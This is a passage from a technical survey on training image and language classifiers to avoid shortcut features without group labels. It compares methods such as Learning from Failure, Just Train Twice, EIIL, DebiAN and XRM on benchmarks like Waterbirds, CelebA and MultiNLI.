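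This happens in practice, and more so when bias-conflicting examples are common. In *SelecMix*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured how often the first model's prediction matched the shortcut on Corrupted CIFAR-10. It matched 77.44% of the time when 0.5% of the training images were bias-conflicting, but only 55.58% of the time when 5% were.

Learning from Failure can also lower accuracy. Lee, Park and colleagues tested it on BFFHQ, a set of face photographs in which most of the young people are women and most of the old people are men. The task is to tell young from old. The method raised accuracy from 60.96% to 69.24% with 1% bias-conflicting images (young men and old women), but lowered it from 82.88% to 79.80% with 5%.

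The value of $q$ determines how strongly the first model resists such examples. Nam and colleagues took 0.7 from the paper that introduced GCE and reported no other value. The cross-entropy ablation corresponds to $q$ near 0, so a low enough value breaks the method, but the ablation doesn't show how wide the safe range is. The first model's training accuracy doesn't help much in choosing $q$ either, since a model can fit bias-aligned images equally well with or without the shortcut.

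Even perfect weights could not make up for having very few bias-conflicting examples. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, used the true shortcut labels of Colored MNIST to control separately how many different bias-conflicting images were available and what share of each minibatch they made up.

| Bias-conflicting share of the available images | Share of each minibatch | Accuracy |
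|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 49.91% |
| 1% | 50% | 67.19% |
| 5% | 1% | 77.97% |
| 5% | 50% | 83.77% |

Showing the network more varied images helped more than showing it the same few more often.

### Making more bias-conflicting examples

The bias-aligned images vary widely in the intended feature, but it always appears together with the shortcut. Lee, Kim and colleagues try to separate the two features inside the network. They train one encoder with GCE to produce a vector $z_b$ meant to hold the shortcut, and another with the weights $W$ to produce a vector $z_i$ meant to hold the intended feature. Each encoder has its own classifier, which receives both vectors, but its loss does not update the other encoder.

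After 10,000 training steps, the method begins to shuffle the $z_b$ vectors within each minibatch, so a pair can combine the shape of one digit with the colour of another. The intended-feature classifier is still trained to predict the label of the image that supplied $z_i$, while the shortcut classifier is trained to predict the label of the image that supplied $z_b$. The delay matters because the two vectors are poorly separated at first. On Colored MNIST with 1% bias-conflicting images, accuracy was 74.03% without swapping, 72.29% with swapping from the start and 81.73% with the delay.

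Feature swapping's advantage over Learning from Failure depends on who ran the comparison. In this setting, Lee, Kim and colleagues measured 61.89% for Learning from Failure, about 20 points less than for feature swapping. Hwang and colleagues reran both and got 78.64% for Learning from Failure and 80.20% for feature swapping, a gap of less than 2 points. In their rerun on BFFHQ with 0.5% bias-conflicting images, feature swapping scored lower, at 61.60% compared with 65.60%. The features of a real face are presumably harder to separate than the colour and shape of a digit.

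SelecMix, the method that Hwang and colleagues propose, avoids the separation by blending whole images. For each image in a minibatch, it picks a partner in one of two ways:

- **Same label, different shortcut.** For a red 0, where red is the usual colour of zeros, the partner might be a green 0.
- **Different label, same shortcut.** The partner might be a red 7.

Since most images are bias-aligned, the partner is probably bias-conflicting in both cases. SelecMix takes a weighted average of the two images' pixels, with at least half the weight on the partner, and uses the partner's label. The result is a new bias-conflicting image with some variation from the first image.

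Finding partners requires a measure of how similar two images' shortcuts are. Hwang and colleagues train a model to place images with the same label close together, and multiply each pair's loss by a power of the model's current similarity for that pair, much as GCE does with $p^q$. Images then cluster by shortcut. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, a classifier fitted to these features identified the corruption 95.45% of the time when 0.5% of images were bias-conflicting, and 87.28% when 5% were. The corresponding figures for Learning from Failure were 77.44% and 55.58%, although Hwang and colleagues used true shortcut labels to fit the classifier.

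With 0.5% bias-conflicting images, SelecMix improved on Learning from Failure's accuracy, from 63.86% to 70.47% on Colored MNIST, from 29.36% to 38.14% on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and from 65.60% to 71.60% on BFFHQ. The choice of which images to mix is essential, since adding ordinary mixing of random pairs to Learning from Failure lowered its accuracy on Colored MNIST to 44.30%.

Using the true shortcut labels to choose partners did not improve accuracy on Colored MNIST at 1% (83.38%, versus 83.55% without them), so inferring the labels no longer limits accuracy there. On BFFHQ, true labels would still add 3.4 points. Hwang and colleagues warn that their datasets satisfy the easy-shortcut assumption by construction, and that their method could increase reliance on the shortcut where the assumption fails.

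Morerio, Ragonesi and Murino (2024), in *Model Debiasing by Learnable Data Augmentation*, also blend images but learn the proportions. They first train a model until it reaches a chosen training accuracy, then split the training set into the images it classifies correctly and those it doesn't. They then mix images from one part with images from the other, adjusting the proportions to make the mixtures hard for the classifier.

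### Committees of biased models

Other successors try to make the first model more biased. Lee, Park and colleagues tested how much this could help. They used true shortcut labels to remove bias-conflicting images from the first model's training set, but still trained the second model on all the images. Removing 80% of the bias-conflicting images raised the second model's accuracy on Colored MNIST from 58.48% to 81.58%. The first model used ordinary cross-entropy, so GCE is unnecessary if its training data are biased enough. Removing 80% of the bias-aligned images as well lowered accuracy to 63.21%, because the first model then had too little data to learn the shortcut.

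Their method, BiasEnsemble, approximates this filter without shortcut labels. It trains five models with GCE for 1,000 steps each, from different random starting points. An image stays in the biased model's training set only if at least three of the five give its true class a probability of 0.99 or more. The vote helps because a shortcut such as gender consists of several visible cues, and one model may rely on lipstick while another relies on hair. On Colored MNIST, the filter kept 99.96% of the bias-aligned images and 1.42% of the bias-conflicting ones. It was less precise on BFFHQ, where it kept 92.22% and 24.37%, respectively.

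The table gives their accuracies with 1% bias-conflicting images.

| Dataset | ERM | Learning from Failure | Feature swapping | Learning from Failure with BiasEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.14% | 76.81% | 79.99% | 81.17% |
| BFFHQ | 60.96% | 69.24% | 66.00% | 75.08% |
| Dogs & Cats (fur colour as shortcut) | 48.06% | 71.72% | 65.74% | 81.52% |
| BAR | 70.55% | 70.16% | 70.33% | 73.36% |

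These figures are somewhat optimistic for all methods, since Lee, Park and colleagues report each run's best test accuracy. On BFFHQ with 5% bias-conflicting images, Learning from Failure alone did worse than ERM, but adding BiasEnsemble raised its accuracy to 85.48%, above ERM's. Averaging the predictions of five GCE models without filtering the data worked less well, because each model still gradually learned the intended feature.

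*Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias* (2023) trains two biased models side by side to address the same memorisation. It updates them on examples that both classify confidently and discards those on which both are unsure. If only one model is confident, that model may have memorised a bias-conflicting example.

Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee*, replace the single first model with a committee. For CelebA, they train 40 small classifiers, each on a random subset of only 300 images, which bias-aligned images are likely to dominate. If a share $s$ of the committee classifies an example correctly, its weight is

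$$w = \frac{1}{s + 0.02}.$$

An example that every committee member gets wrong has a weight of 50, one that half of them get right has 1.9, and one that all of them get right has 0.98. The committee also learns from the second model's predictions during training, so bias-conflicting examples that the second model has learned to classify correctly gradually lose weight.

On CelebA hair colour, the committee reached 88.90% accuracy averaged over groups, compared with 84.24% for Learning from Failure. But the committee uses features from self-supervised training, which needs no class labels, and ordinary training on those features raised accuracy from 70.25% to 80.48%. For heavy makeup, ordinary training on the features reached 66.30%, about the same as Learning from Failure, and the committee added 4 points.

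### Deliberately weak models in language tasks

Language researchers developed similar methods by adapting earlier ones that trained a model against a known shortcut. In those earlier methods, they built a biased model by hand, such as one that reads only the second sentence of a pair. To handle unknown shortcuts, they replaced it with a model too weak to learn much beyond shortcuts. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) lists less training data, a smaller network, GCE and fewer passes through the data as ways to produce such a model.

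In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) train the weak model on only 2,000 of MultiNLI's 392,000 sentence pairs, for three passes. It has the same architecture as their main model, the pretrained language network BERT. They chose these numbers without shortcut labels, by looking for settings where the weak model was 60% to 70% accurate on the remaining training pairs and gave most of its predictions a probability above 0.9. Confidence matters because each example's weight in the main model's loss is one minus the weak model's probability for the correct label, so a weak model with low confidence would give nearly all examples similar weights.

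Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, instead limited the weak model's size. They used TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters compared with the main model's 110 million, and trained it on the full dataset. They then examined 1,000 training pairs that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of them, it had predicted a contradiction and the second sentence contained a negation. In another 43%, it had predicted that the second sentence follows from the first, and the two shared many words. Researchers had already identified both shortcuts by hand.

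Sanh and colleagues combine the models through a product of experts, which adds the two models' scores for each class before computing the loss. Only the main model's parameters change, and only the main model makes predictions afterwards. For two classes, let $w$ and $m$ be the weak and main models' scores in favour of the correct one. The gradient on $m$ then has size

$$1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(m+w)}}.$$

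At $m = 0$, this is 0.95 if the weak model is confidently wrong ($w = -3$), 0.50 if it is undecided ($w = 0$) and 0.05 if it is confidently right ($w = 3$). The main model therefore learns little from examples that the shortcut already explains.

The main test is HANS, a set of sentence pairs with high word overlap. The second sentence follows from the first in only half of the pairs, so a model that relies on overlap gets the other half wrong.

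| Model of Sanh and colleagues | MultiNLI | HANS, second sentence follows | HANS, it does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% |
| TinyBERT, the weak model | 66.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| BERT, product of experts | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% |
| BERT, product of experts plus ordinary loss | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% |

TinyBERT follows the overlap shortcut almost perfectly, as intended for the first model. The main model's accuracy doubles on pairs where the shortcut misleads, but falls by 17 points where the shortcut is right. Overall accuracy on HANS rises from 62.4% to 68.8%, while accuracy on MultiNLI itself falls by 3 points. Adding the ordinary loss recovers most of those 3 points but gives up about half of the gain on misleading pairs. On a harder portion of MultiNLI, the product of experts did not improve accuracy (76.5%, compared with 77.0% for ordinary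 training).

Utama and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Their product of experts raised HANS accuracy from 61.5% to 68.5% but lowered MultiNLI accuracy from 84.5% to 80.7%. Gradually reducing the weak model's influence during training recovered 1.2 points on MultiNLI and lost 1.7 on HANS. Weighting examples worked as well on HANS (68.6%) as the product of experts, whereas Nam and colleagues had found weighting clearly better than combining predictions on coloured digits.

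The weak model was about as useful on HANS as a hand-built model that detects word overlap, which gave 67.9% with the product of experts and 69.2% with weights. It also transferred better to four other inference datasets, which Utama and colleagues tested using a third technique that makes the main model less confident on examples that are easy for the weak model. Targeting word overlap improved accuracy on two of the datasets and reduced it by about half a point on the other two. Using the weak model improved accuracy on all four, by 0.4 to 3.0 points.

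These methods can also have too few bias-conflicting examples to learn from. Sanh and colleagues added a prefix to 20,000 MultiNLI pairs as an artificial shortcut, with the prefix revealing the label in a chosen share of them. When that share was 60% or more, the product of experts performed better than ordinary training, but accuracy fell for both as the share approached 100%.

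## Just Train Twice: upweighting the first model's errors

Just Train Twice is simpler than Learning from Failure. The first model trains with the ordinary loss, the second starts only when the first has finished, and every training example gets one of just two weights. Liu and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Train a first model by ERM for $T$ epochs, or passes through the training data.
2. Collect the error set $E$, which consists of all training examples that this model misclassifies.
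3. Build a new training set that contains every example in $E$ $\lambda$ times and every other example once.
4. Train a second model on the new set by ERM, and discard the first.

The second model therefore minimises

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell_i(\theta) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell_i(\theta).$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this is ordinary training. Liu and colleagues chose $T$ and $\lambda$ by the second model's worst-group accuracy on the validation set. They used $T = 60$ epochs and $\lambda = 100$ for Waterbirds, $T = 1$ and $\lambda = 50$ for CelebA, and $T = 2$ and $\lambda = 6$ for both MultiNLI and CivilComments.

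### When to stop the first model

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy is high when the first model trains for 40 to 60 epochs and drops outside that range. With too little training, the model has not learned the shortcut well, so its errors fall on all kinds of images. If training goes on too long, the model memorises the bias-conflicting images, which then drop out of the error set, and the second model ends up close to an ordinary ERM model.

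Sixty epochs is still early for this first model because it learns slowly. Its learning rate was 0.00001, a hundredth of the rate that worked best for ERM, and its penalty on large weights was 10,000 times as strong. Waterbirds is also small, so 60 epochs come to only about 4,500 updates of 64 images each. A single epoch on CelebA comes to about 1,270 updates of 128 images each.

Knowing a good value of $T$ for one dataset therefore helps little in choosing it for another, and finding a good value usually requires group labels. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) retested Just Train Twice on four datasets and found that, without group labels for choosing settings, it improved on ERM only on MNIST.

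Later work has kept the one-epoch first model for CelebA. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) uses its predictions in place of gender labels to decide which parts of a normally trained network to remove. Accuracy on an unbiased test set rose from 76.5% to 87.5%, averaged over the three best runs.

### What the error set contains

Liu and colleagues used the true group labels to check which groups the first model's errors came from. They measured recall, the share of the worst group that is in the error set, and precision, the share of the error set that comes from the worst group.

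| Dataset | Worst group | Recall | Precision | Group's share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 87.5% | 19.1% | 1.2% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 94.7% | 9.4% | 0.9% |
| MultiNLI | Neutral pairs with a negation | 67.1% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments that mention Christians | 96.9% | 7.8% | 0.9% |

The error set misses little of the worst group, but most of what it contains comes from elsewhere. On Waterbirds, it includes 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land among a total of about 257 images. To describe the rest, Liu and colleagues report each group's enrichment, which is its share of the error set divided by its share of the training data. Together with the group sizes and $\lambda = 100$, these figures determine roughly how the training data change:

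| Group | Training images | Enrichment | Images in error set | Share of data before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 15.92 | 49 | 1.2% | 16% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 6.97 | 68 | 3.8% | 23% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 2.40 | 136 | 22.0% | 48% |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.02 | 4 | 73.0% | 13% |

For example, the new training set contains 49 images of waterbirds on land 100 times each and another 7 once each, for a total of 4,907 of its 30,238 images.

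More than half of the error set is waterbirds on water, which are bias-aligned. The first model misclassifies 13% of these images but only 0.1% of landbirds on land, so the error-set formula fits poorly here because it assumes one error rate for all bias-aligned images. The error set also misses about half of the 240 bias-conflicting images, mostly landbirds on water.

Even so, the reweighting removes most of the correlation. In the original data, 85% of the images with a water background show waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of those with a land background. After upweighting, the figures are 68% and 56%, so the background helps little in predicting the label. However, 257 images now make up 85% of the training data.

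On CelebA, by contrast, repeating the error set 50 times raises the blond share among both sexes, from 2% to about 30% among men and from 24% to about 88% among women. Blond men have an enrichment of 10.44 in the error set and blond women 5.42, compared with 0.32 for other men and 0.01 for other women. Blond women make up about three quarters of the error set because they far outnumber blond men.

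Gender therefore still predicts hair colour, and a rule using gender alone would be right on about 83% of the upweighted data. Upweighting has instead changed the class balance, raising the share of blond faces from 15% of the data to about 72%.

For the two text datasets, the error set is even less related to the shortcut. The MultiNLI error set contains about 30% of all training pairs, and no group has an enrichment above 2.2. On CivilComments, the first model has mainly identified the rare class, toxic comments. The enrichment is between 8.48 and 8.58 for toxic comments and below 0.1 for non-toxic ones, whichever identity they mention. A model that called every comment non-toxic would produce almost the same pattern, with an enrichment of 8.8 for every toxic group.

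### Group composition and class balance

Liu and colleagues altered the Waterbirds error set in several ways to find out what makes it useful. When they swapped each image for a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. When they removed the waterbirds on water, it fell to 80.7%. The number of images from each group therefore matters much more than which images they are, and including the bias-aligned waterbirds helps worst-group accuracy.

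Liu and colleagues attribute this to class imbalance. Only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, so the second model benefits from extra waterbirds on any background. In a further test, replacing the bias-aligned images in the error set with random bias-aligned images significantly lowered worst-group accuracy. This fits their explanation, because about 77% of bias-aligned images are landbirds on land, so the replacement removes most of the extra waterbirds. However, they kept $\lambda$ and the other settings as tuned for the original error set, which may exaggerate the drop in accuracy from removing images.

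Knowing exactly which examples are bias-conflicting is not enough either. When Liu and colleagues used the true labels to upweight all bias-conflicting examples and no others, worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, compared with 86.7% and 81.1% for Just Train Twice. A single weight for all bias-conflicting images can't balance both the backgrounds and the classes in Waterbirds. Repeating these images 19 times would balance the backgrounds within each class almost perfectly, but waterbirds would still be only 23% of the data.

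If class balance explains part of Just Train Twice's gain, balancing the classes alone should achieve some of it. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) lists results for a method that weights the classes equally and uses no error set. On CelebA, this method reached 76.8% worst-group accuracy, about the same as the 75.6% listed for Just Train Twice. On Waterbirds, it reached only 74.5%, compared with 85.6% for Just Train Twice. These results match the shares calculated above. The error set adds something beyond class balance on Waterbirds, where it breaks the link between class and background, but apparently not on CelebA, where the link between class and gender remains.

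### Choosing the examples again at every step

An older approach also gives more weight to high-loss examples without using group labels, but it chooses them anew throughout training. It minimises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the training data:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \max_{q} \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\, \ell_i(\theta), \qquad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i = 1.$$

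The maximizing $q$ gives a weight of $1/(\alpha n)$ to each of the $\alpha n$ examples with the highest losses and zero to all others. Because the allowed choices of $q$ include equal weights on the members of any group that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data, CVaR is never lower than the average loss of such a group. A low CVaR therefore guarantees a low average loss for every group of at least that size, however the group is defined.

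This guarantee helps little in practice. CVaR DRO, which trains a model to minimise CVaR, reached 75.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in Liu and colleagues' experiments, 3.3 points above ERM. The best $\alpha$ was 0.2, which selects 959 images, although the worst group, waterbirds on land, has only 56. This group made up between 1% and 10% of the selected images during training, compared with 19% of the error set, and at some points the selection included as few as 20% of the group's images. On CelebA, the best $\alpha$ exactly matched the size of the smallest group, blond men, but the selection included only 13% of them.

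Liu and colleagues tested whether the constant reselection was to blame by making Just Train Twice more like CVaR DRO. They trained the first model for 50 epochs as usual but replaced the error set with the second model's current errors every $K$ epochs.

| Accuracy on Waterbirds | $K = 10$ | $K = 20$ | $K = 30$ | $K = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group | 77.1% | 72.1% | 86.8% | 88.6% |
| Average | 89.2% | 86.3% | 91.4% | 93.1% |

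Updating the error set frequently lowered accuracy by more than 10 points, probably because the second model soon fits the upweighted images, which then leave the error set and lose their extra weight before the model has stopped relying on the background. But updating every 50 epochs gave slightly higher accuracy than the standard method, which never updates the set and reached 86.7%. The results therefore show only that frequent updates do harm, not that holding the error set fixed is critical, which is what Liu and colleagues conclude.

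CVaR also has a more basic limitation. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, consider the case where the loss is simply 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. For a model with error rate $\varepsilon$,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min\left(1, \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\right).$$

Minimising CVaR is then no better than minimising the average error. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a model that misclassifies exactly the 5% of images that are bias-conflicting has a CVaR of 0.25, and so does a model that misclassifies a random 5%. This result does not apply exactly to networks, because they train on a continuous loss. But CVaR still treats all high losses alike, whereas Just Train Twice assumes that a model's early errors come mostly from the shortcut.

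### The resemblance to boosting

Boosting, a family of methods that goes back to 1990, also trains a model, gives more weight to the examples it gets wrong and trains another. It repeats this for many rounds and combines all the models, usually to raise average accuracy. Just Train Twice reweights the examples only once and discards the first model, since combining it with the second would bring back some of the reliance on the shortcut.

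Zhai and colleagues analyse a predictor that picks one of several models at random for each example, and show that choosing the probabilities to minimise its CVaR is equivalent to a form of boosting. Suppose five models are each 90% accurate, and at least four of them classify any given example correctly. Each model alone has a CVaR of 1 at $\alpha = 0.1$, but picking among them with equal probability gives a CVaR of 0.2. The benefit depends on the models making different errors, and models that rely on the same shortcut tend to make the same ones.

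The neural classification trees of Garg and colleagues also sort examples by errors over several rounds, but inside a single network. Each round splits every branch into an easy branch and a hard branch, and training continues with these branches as the new labels. For a new image, the branch with the highest score determines the predicted class and indicates whether the image resembles the easy or the hard examples. The hard branches received 82% of the landbirds on water and 73% of the blond men.

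### Sharpening the error set

Most attempts to improve the error set address memorisation. Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, keep the first model from memorising by giving every training example its own adjustable offset $b_i$, with one value per class. Training adds the offset to the network's output $f_\theta(x_i)$, so that the loss becomes

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i) + c\, b_i,\; y_i\big),$$

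where $c$ sets the strength of the offsets. All offsets start at zero, and gradient descent adjusts them along with the network. A single step changes $c\,b_i$ in proportion to $c^2$, so with a large $c$ the offsets adapt quickly.

The network soon fits the bias-aligned examples through the shortcut, and their offsets stay small. On a bias-conflicting example, the loss stays high until the offset is large enough to produce the right label, after which training does little to make the network memorise the example. Li and colleagues then remove the offsets and collect the examples the network gets wrong. Like the GCE loss in Learning from Failure, the technique comes from research on wrongly labelled data.

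The length of the first stage matters much less with strong offsets. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when the first stage runs longer than usually works well.

| Offset strength $c$ | $T = 80$ | $T = 100$ | $T = 120$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no offsets) | 82.2% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
| 20 | 84.7% | 81.8% | 77.2% |
| 50 | 88.6% | 88.2% | 86.9% |
| 70 | 88.8% | 88.8% | 88.5% |

At 120 epochs, the offsets improve the result by almost 20 points. When $T$ is well chosen, they improve it by about 3 (the best results were 87.1% without offsets and 90.2% with them). Li and colleagues also continue training the first model on the reweighted data instead of training a new one, which gave better results at every value of $T$ they tried. A model that relies heavily on the shortcut can therefore still be a good starting point for the second stage.

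*Diffusing DeBias* (2025) also aims to give the first model nothing to memorise, by training it on synthetic bias-aligned images made by an image generator.

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, uses memorisation instead of preventing it. Kumar's premise is that a network's prediction for a memorised image depends on fine details and changes easily. Kumar trains a network on Waterbirds until it converges, blurs every training image and flags those whose predicted class changes. This flagged about 70% of the images in both bias-conflicting groups, but only 7.3% of the landbirds on land and 3.5% of the waterbirds on water.

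Of the 462 flagged images, 36.6% are bias-conflicting. The share is higher in Just Train Twice's error set, about 46%, but that set includes only about half of all bias-conflicting images. Retraining with equal sampling of flagged and unflagged images in each class raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups. The method doesn't require choosing $T$, but the evidence comes from a single run on one dataset with one blur setting. Equal sampling also balances the two classes, and Kumar does not measure how much of the gain comes from that alone.

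Another way to avoid memorisation is to examine a model's predictions on examples it never trained on. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, show how much using held-out examples can matter, although they use true group labels instead of an error set. They trained a network on 70% of the Waterbirds training images, then refitted its final layer with group DRO on the other 30%. Worst-group accuracy was 89.6%, compared with 75.2% when they refitted the layer on images the network had already trained on.

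*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) applies the same principle without group labels in training. It uses XRM, which trains two networks on separate halves of the data so that every example gets a prediction from the network that was not trained on it. These predictions adjust the main model's scores during training.

LaBonte and colleagues also work with held-out examples and question whether errors are the right signal. They adjust only the final layer of an ERM model, using a small selection of these examples. One version selects the examples on which an early-stopped model has the highest loss, much as Just Train Twice does. Another requires no labels and selects the examples on which the early-stopped model and the fully trained one disagree most. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

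| Held-out examples selected | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| By the early model's loss | 92.2% | 80.4% | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| By disagreement | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

The Waterbirds figures are weak evidence about selection, because the held-out images come from the balanced validation set. Selecting by the early model's loss works best on MultiNLI, but on CivilComments it does almost 15 points worse than choosing at random.

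LaBonte and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on CivilComments falls during training, the opposite of what Just Train Twice assumes, so early errors don't reliably indicate which groups the finished model fails on. Disagreement between the two models can still identify relevant examples, because it works whichever model relies more on the shortcut.

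## Inferring explicit groups from a model's predictions

Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice use the first model's behaviour to weight individual examples. Other methods use it to divide the training data into groups, each of which stands in for a missing group or environment. Group DRO can then use the inferred groups as if they were real, and people can inspect each group to see what its examples have in common.

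### Environment inference

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, reverse the logic of invariant risk minimisation (IRM). If $f(x)$ is a model's output and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are two known environments, IRM aims for

$$E[y \mid f(x) = h,\, e_1] = E[y \mid f(x) = h,\, e_2] \quad \text{for every output } h.$$

Their method, EIIL, instead keeps a first model fixed and looks for the environments in which this model violates the constraint most.

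To measure the violation, EIIL borrows IRM's penalty. This multiplies the model's scores by a number $w$ and takes the derivative of the loss in each environment at $w = 1$. A negative derivative means that the model should be more confident in that environment, and a positive one that it should be less confident. EIIL gives every training example a probability $q_i$ of belonging to the first environment, whose loss is then

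$$R_1(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\, \ell\big(w f(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The second environment uses $1 - q_i$ instead. Gradient ascent adjusts the $q_i$ to make the derivatives as large as possible, whatever their sign.

Suppose a first model uses only the background and gives every bird on water a 90% chance of being a waterbird and every bird on land a 10% chance. Of 100 images, 45 show waterbirds on water, 45 show landbirds on land, 5 show waterbirds on land, and 5 show landbirds on water. The derivative is $-0.22$ for each bias-aligned image and $+1.98$ for each bias-conflicting one, so it sums to zero over all the images. Three ways to divide the images give the following results.

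| Division | Waterbirds among water images, by environment | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 90% and 90% | 0 and 0 |
| By class | 100% and 0% | 0 and 0 |
| By whether bird and background match | 100% and 0% | −0.20 and +0.20 |

The last division gives the largest possible penalty because it puts all the negative derivatives in one environment and all the positive ones in the other. Dividing by class violates the constraint just as much but reveals nothing about the background, and in this example the penalty rules it out. Creager and colleagues prove that if the first model relies only on the shortcut, separating bias-aligned from bias-conflicting examples maximally violates the constraint.

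On the real Waterbirds images, EIIL put most of both bias-conflicting groups in the same environment. The partition was more useful when the first model was not fully trained. For the much larger CivilComments dataset, Creager and colleagues replaced the gradient search with a faster procedure that sorts examples by the model's confidence and separates the classes within each confidence level. With their first model, this amounted to separating errors from correct predictions, as Just Train Twice does. EIIL then passes the partition to group DRO instead of giving the errors a fixed weight.

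EIIL needs class labels and an initial model, and outputs two environments. It learns a separate $q_i$ for each training example, so it cannot assign new examples, such as those in a validation set, to an environment. Creager and colleagues used worst-group validation accuracy to choose settings, which requires group labels.

The partition is wrong when the first model relies on the intended feature. Creager and colleagues tested this on a two-class Colored MNIST by varying the share of labels they flipped at random. With more than 20% flipped, colour predicted the label better than shape did, the first model relied on colour, and EIIL did at least as well as IRM with hand-made environments. With less than 10% flipped, the first model relied on shape, and EIIL failed although ordinary training did well. When they replaced the first model with a hand-written colour rule, EIIL worked at every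 noise level.

### DebiAN: a discoverer and a classifier take turns

EIIL finds its environments once, before the second model starts training. Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022) argue in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* that a classifier may learn different shortcuts at different stages, so a single inspection can miss some. Their method, DebiAN, alternates between updating a classifier and updating a second network, the discoverer, which looks for groups that the classifier treats unequally. Creager and colleagues had also tried alternating updates with EIIL, but saw no benefit.

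The discoverer works within one class at a time and assigns each image a probability of belonging to each of two sides. Let $\bar P_1$ and $\bar P_2$ be the classifier's average probability for the correct class on the two sides, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the shares of images assigned to them. The discoverer minimises

$$-\log\lvert \bar P_1 - \bar P_2 \rvert \; - \; \log\big(1 - \lvert s_1 - s_2 \rvert\big).$$

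The first term rewards a large gap in the classifier's performance. The second prevents the discoverer from assigning every image to one side, which would produce a large but meaningless gap.

The second term also makes small groups harder to isolate, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a class has 95 bias-aligned images on which the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and 5 bias-conflicting ones on which it gives 0.2. Separating the two groups exactly produces a gap of 0.7 and a balance factor, $1 - |s_1 - s_2|$, of 0.1. Moving 45 bias-aligned images to the smaller side reduces the gap to 0.07 and raises the balance factor to 1. The product is 0.07 in both cases and for any number of moved images in between, so all these partitions have the same loss. The partition the discoverer learns then depends on what it can detect in the images.

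DebiAN weights the classifier's loss on each image by one plus the probability that the image belongs to the group where the classifier does worse. No weight exceeds 2, far less than Just Train Twice uses on the image datasets. DebiAN can correct its groups during training, but it does not end with a usable partition. In a test on digits with two colour shortcuts, the discoverer distinguished bias-aligned from bias-conflicting images with 60% to 70% accuracy after the first epoch, for both colours. Its accuracy then drifted towards chance (50%) as the classifier relied less on the colours. One can obtain a lasting partition by freezing the classifier and training only the discoverer.

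DebiAN needs no shortcut labels, and its discoverer can assign new images to groups. In scene photographs, it separated bedrooms by the size of the bed and restaurants by whether they were indoors or outdoors. An ordinary classifier did worse on bedrooms with small beds and on outdoor restaurants. However, the loss favors any split between images that are easy and hard for the classifier, whether or not a shortcut causes the difference. The method also assumes that the shortcut has two values or varies along a single scale. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li and colleagues report that such methods, including EIIL and DebiAN, perform poorly when several shortcuts coexist.

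### XRM: mistakes on held-out examples

EIIL and DebiAN both use predictions on images that the network trained on, so memorisation can hide the network's reliance on the shortcut, as it can in Just Train Twice. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem on Waterbirds. With an earlier method of inferring groups, worst-group accuracy reached 79% if the first model stopped training at the best point, which had to be found using group labels, but fell to 68% if it trained for too long.

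XRM, short for cross-risk minimisation, uses predictions on held-out examples instead:

1. Divide the training data at random between two networks, the twins, so that each trains on one half.
2. At each training step, have each twin also predict the examples in the other's half.
3. Where such a prediction is confident, replace the example's training label with the predicted class, with a probability that depends on the confidence.
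4. Train each twin on its own half with the current labels.
5. When training ends, put every example whose original label either twin gets wrong in one environment, and all others in the second.

If the twin predicts its preferred class with probability $p$ and there are $C$ classes, the chance of replacing the label is

$$\frac{C}{C-1}\left(p - \frac{1}{C}\right).$$

With two classes this is $2p - 1$, so a prediction made with 95% confidence replaces the label 90% of the time, and one made with 55% confidence replaces it 10% of the time. Few labels change at the start of training, when the twins' confidence is close to 50%.

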